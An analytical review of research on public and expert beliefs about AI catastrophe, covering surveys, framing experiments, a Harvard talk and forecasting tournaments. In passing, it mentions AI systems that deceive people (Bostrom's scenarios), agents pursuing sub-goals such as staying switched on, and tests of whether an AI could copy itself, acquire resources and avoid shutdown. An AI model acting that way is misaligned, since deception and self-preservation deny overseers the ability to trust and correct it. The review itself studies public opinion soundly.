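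Suspicion of AI also depends on what people think the technology is like. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies of belief in conspiracy theories about AI, with 1,897 participants in total. Some of these theories accuse governments and corporations, and others accuse AI itself, for instance of intentionally collecting information "in order to monitor and control humanity". In an initial survey of 300 people, those who thought AI could operate without human help believed such theories more (a correlation of 0.32), and those who thought its interests matched ours believed them less (−0.19). Later experiments described a shopping or banking AI as more or less autonomous, and as more or less aligned with its users' interests. Participants who read about an autonomous AI with interests of its own became more inclined to believe the conspiracy theories.

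Autonomy and conflicting goals also worry many AI safety researchers, so it makes sense that these features made people warier. But the participants went further than the evidence, because a description of a self-directed shopping assistant is not a reason to think that AI is secretly plotting against humanity. Zhao and colleagues' experiments therefore suggest that people can draw too strong a conclusion from a relevant fact, which is different from having a suspicious temperament.

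An older study of 325 people came closer to measuring beliefs about catastrophe. Participants rated the plausibility and probability of scenarios from Nick Bostrom's 2014 work on superintelligence, in which AI systems become better at deceiving people as they become more intelligent. Among participants who reported knowing about machine learning, Dark Triad traits correlated with these ratings. In the whole sample, Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted how people saw the risks of present-day, narrow AI, even after the researchers controlled for broader personality traits. If manipulative people do find deceptive AI more plausible, they might be projecting their own motives onto it or be quicker to notice when deception would be useful. The finding about Bostrom's scenarios is limited because it comes from a subgroup whose expertise was self-reported, and because deception is only one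 step toward catastrophe.

Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the worry well. Self-reported knowledge of AI did not predict overall concern in Travis M.'s survey, whether the analysis tested for a straight-line or a curved relationship. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Uğur and Dursun found slightly higher general AI anxiety among people who use AI than among people who don't (3.82 against 3.60), but the difference disappeared when they adjusted for age, gender, marital status and employment.

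### Expecting the end of the world

Some critics treat fear of AI as a new version of the old belief that the end is near. Matthew Billet and colleagues provide the best evidence on this in *End of world beliefs are common*. They began with six pilot studies of 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, and used them to build a questionnaire with five dimensions:

- how soon the end will come
- how far humans will cause it
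- how far a divine or supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the respondent personally has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

In Billet and colleagues' main study of 1,409 American adults, nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people to compare them, so this share may not exactly match that of the country as a whole. Evangelicals and Muslims were more likely than others to expect a divine cause and to see the end as a step towards something better. Nonreligious people thought the end was further off.

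Each participant then read about one of five categories of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

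People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, as were people who thought humans would cause it. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support measures to prevent the disaster. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet gives the example of two people who expect an apocalypse, one because of climate change and the other because of prophecy, and says they will react very differently to environmental policy. An apocalyptic outlook can therefore lead to dismissal as well as concern. The researchers were puzzled that people who looked forward to the end tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action against it.

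These patterns remained after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conspiracy thinking, religious fundamentalism and political conservatism, so apocalyptic belief doesn't merely reflect an anxious or suspicious personality. The controls still can't establish what causes what, because the researchers randomly assigned the risks but not the beliefs about the end of the world. A judgment about a specific danger could produce the general belief. For example, someone who has read about nuclear weapons and concluded that they are very dangerous will probably report both that nuclear war is a severe risk and that humans may end the world.

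The study also provides limited evidence about AI. Unregulated AI was one example in the technological category, which only about 280 people would have read about if the five groups were of equal size. The published summaries describe reactions to global risks in general. If a person tends to see every danger as severe, that would be a reason to doubt their view of AI, but Billet and colleagues would need to ask about AI separately to show how much of the concern about it comes from that tendency.

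### Can a questionnaire detect too much optimism?

Psychologists have paid less attention to the traits of people who dismiss the risk. In *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025), Montag and colleagues studied a new construct, AI pessimism aversion, which they define as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. In their international sample of 543 people, those with an internal locus of control, who feel in control of their own lives, had more positive attitudes to AI. Pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of this link.

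One possible reason is that people who feel in control of their own lives assume that humanity will stay in control of AI. This would be a poor inference, because a person can run their own life well and still have no influence over what an AI company builds. But Montag and colleagues' study was cross-sectional, so their statistical model can't establish what came first. People might equally become averse to pessimism because they already like AI.

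The larger difficulty is that to call a view *overly* optimistic, a researcher needs to know how much optimism the evidence supports, and a researcher can't learn that from a questionnaire. An engineer who has spent a year studying the arguments for AI catastrophe and found them weak might say that AI's benefits will outweigh its dangers. A student who has never heard of those arguments might say the same. The two could get the same score, although only the student has neglected the dangers. If the engineer is wrong about the arguments, the optimism is unjustified, but it comes from a mistake in reasoning rather than an aversion to bad news.

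Montag and colleagues' results add to this doubt, because scores for pessimism aversion overlapped strongly with answers to single questions about positive and negative attitudes to AI. The scale may therefore mostly measure whether people like AI. Pessimism aversion was also largely unrelated to risk avoidance, although the researchers had expected people who avoid risks to show less of it. This suggests that dismissal, at least as this scale measures it, does not simply reflect a willingness to take risks.

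A better test would measure neglect directly, by asking optimists to describe the main arguments for AI catastrophe before they rate the danger. Someone who can explain an argument and say why it fails has not neglected it. Researchers could also let optimists choose between reading good and bad news about AI, to see whether they repeatedly avoid the bad news. The same tests would work for pessimists, who may be just as unable to state the case against their own view.

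### The party split

Americans' concern now differs more clearly by political ideology than by most of these traits. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

The partisan split over AI risk seems to be recent. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to express a milder worry, that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, in a Pew Research Center survey cited in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited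 about AI* (2026). In October 2025, Travis M. also found no link between political leaning and overall concern. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The survey questions differ too much to show exactly when the split began.

Group loyalty could explain it, since people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians and media on their own side. Personality changes too slowly to produce a 19-point rise in three years. In the September poll, independents, at 45%, were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This would make sense if events had alarmed people generally while loyalty held Republican concern down. The evidence is weak, though, because many independents lean towards one party and the two parties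 differ in many ways besides loyalty.

People may also worry more about a powerful technology when they distrust the government in charge of it. Republicans were more worried than Democrats while a Democrat was president, but five months after Donald Trump returned to office, the difference was gone. A liberal who thinks the Trump administration will regulate AI badly has a reason to raise their estimate of the danger without copying a party line. If distrust were the whole explanation, however, conservatives' concern about extinction should have fallen after the change of president, and it stayed the same. Alarming news about AI may have offset any reassurance they felt from the new government.

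People may also disagree about whom to believe. The message-testing firm Engagious told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Liberals may have heard the warnings as an admission against the speakers' own interests, while conservatives may have heard a sales pitch or a plea for regulation. Both are reasonable reactions to a statement from an interested party. Respondents supported all six policies tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so partisan disagreement about the danger need not lead to disagreement about policy.

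Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same warning and randomly attributing it to a Democratic senator, a Republican senator or a scientist with no known politics. If Republicans' concern rose only when the warning was attributed to the Republican, the argument itself would not explain the divide between the parties. Pollsters would also have to ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, because liberals and conservatives could give the same probability and still differ over how much concern it deserves.

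## What happens when people meet warnings, arguments and new evidence?

Surveys of this kind record what people think but not what would change their minds. To find that out, researchers run framing experiments, which randomly assign people to different presentations of an issue and then compare their views. A difference in views is evidence of an error only if the presentations contain the same information.

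### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature: "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines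 in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

Participants who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If such warnings reduced concern about immediate harms, these participants should also have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how the two groups' ratings of immediate harms differed.

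| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, an increase, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact narrowly missed significance (its adjusted P value was 0.051, and the usual cut-off is 0.05). This is the only result that fits the critics' claim, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment.

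These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, at least in the first few minutes. But participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Extinction warnings might still displace other subjects there, which the experiments did not test.

In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of both about equally. That looks like scope neglect, although a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate extinction above harms people already consider very serious.

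### Wording, tone and vividness

The headlines may have told readers something new, so their reaction doesn't reveal a bias. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the wording. Some critics think that describing AI in human terms leads people to misjudge what it can do, which increases their fears. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest videos and products. In one version, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

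Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and 718 of them passed the comprehension tests. Their views changed by about the same amount whichever version they read. Bayes factors compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, they favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including one about humans losing control of AI. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Reading about machines that "think" for years could still influence people's views, even if reading about them in one sitting doesn't.

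Another 97 participants read excerpts about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. The second finding is weaker, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and did not compare this group with another. The evidence was again inconclusive on whether the reading changed participants' views about loss of control, the topic closest to AI catastrophe.

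*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an Oxford master's dissertation by Roniger, tested how the emotional tone of a warning affects readers. It divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read an article explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth read none. One article focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived existential risk the most, even though readers found it less credible than the other two. About 9% of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the group that read no article.

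The hopeful article described ways to reduce the risk, which is a good reason to give a lower estimate, and the frightening article left them out. The result therefore doesn't show that fear distorted anyone's judgment. To isolate the effect of emotion, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same facts in different tones. Roniger also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

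The effect of vividness is more likely to be a bias. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A statistic is usually better evidence of how common a harm is, so these readers gave more weight to the weaker evidence. The same tendency would probably make people worry more about harms that already have victims than about extinction, which has none yet.

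### Believing a warning and acting on it

An article can raise someone's estimate of a risk without making them do anything about it. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work. The articles had small effects on people's intentions to read more about the risks or talk about them. Coleman and colleagues likewise found it hard to change people's priorities with arguments.

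Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

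A forced choice produces a ranking, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people who see it alone. The researchers also did not check whether anyone went on to sign a petition. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly aims to build public demand for AI regulation. That is no reason to reject the ranking, but it helps explain why the paper moves from testing messages to campaign strategy.

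Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result to three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. These ideas come from research on other subjects, and their test measured none of them. The first barrier fits their results badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did better than those about existential risk. In focus groups, people who responded strongly to the theme of children also kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The third barrier is more plausible, since people can easily relate jobs and children to their own lives. But respondents may simply have thought that AI was more likely to take their job than to kill everyone, in which case their choice doesn't show that they struggled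 to engage with the danger.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and afterwards. These attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

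The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) stuck with the same one of seven probability ranges, and those new to the subject were the most likely to change their answer.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
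| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Another attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. Two experts (20%) moved down, too few to establish a trend.

We would expect newcomers to shift more than experts if people were responding sensibly to the arguments, because experts have probably heard them already. We would also expect it if newcomers were easily swayed by a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and take this as further evidence that these people genuinely updated their beliefs. But people also grow more confident when a bad argument persuades them. Presenting an equally polished case against the danger to a second audience would have been a better check. If newcomers had moved just as far in the other direction, the speaker's skill would be the more likely explanation.

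The study had no control group, so the rise may partly reflect pressure to agree with a speaker the audience had just heard for an hour. The speaker also co-wrote the paper. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting median was about 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Attendees also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, when people whose views had just changed might have been readier to call themselves beginners.

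### What AI experts know and what they believe

If newcomers move because the arguments are new to them, then perhaps AI experts who dismiss the risk haven't met the arguments either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, put this to the test with 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly says that only 21% *had* heard of it.)

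Experts who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

The evidence for that is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and most of these came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. They knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than the other respondents,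 so they may have produced much of the correlation. A sceptic could also argue that concern comes from knowing too little about machine learning, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about it.

Field also randomly assigned participants to one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI, served as the baseline. Concern rose slightly overall, but the increase was not statistically significant, and people reacted similarly to all four readings. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's introduction should have raised concern more than the WIRED article did. However, only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so Field could have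 detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading can also teach people only a little.

Some participants gave reasons for being unmoved. One objected to the argument itself, complaining that the reading's author would "extrapolate naively" from a set of data points. The experts' views were less polarised than the labels "doomer" and "sceptic" suggest. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

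### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to change their minds. In its 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, AI specialists thought extinction by AI was far more likely than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) did, and neither group persuaded the other. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to find out why they disagreed.

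In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the outcome in the Harvard question, because permanent AI rule could fall outside it if people survived in large numbers.

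| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times. The debate explained little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

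Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance does not explain their disagreement well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

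The concerned group and the sceptics agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave fairly similar chances (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

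Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

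If two groups have seen the same arguments and their estimates still differ by a factor of more than a hundred, at least one group is badly wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible reason why the disagreement persisted, but they did not test for it. They also chose people who already disagreed strongly, so a random sample of experts might have converged more. The disagreement is about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments by AI's proponents and critics on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise concludes that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions rather than morals.

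### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three others on AI benchmarks, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

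The group that was more worried about AI was therefore less wrong about its progress. This is some evidence against the idea that people worry because they believe hype, since even the more worried group underestimated progress. But all four questions measured the same wave of progress in language models, so they are closer to one test than to four separate ones. The specialists also did worse than superforecasters where technology progressed more slowly than expected. They had expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may simply expect rapid progress in their own fields, which would explain both results.

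The two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions overall. Every correlation between individual forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk was close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute measured accuracy across all subjects, so this result doesn't rule out a link between risk estimates and accuracy about AI in particular. None of the 38 questions was about whether a very capable AI would turn against people.
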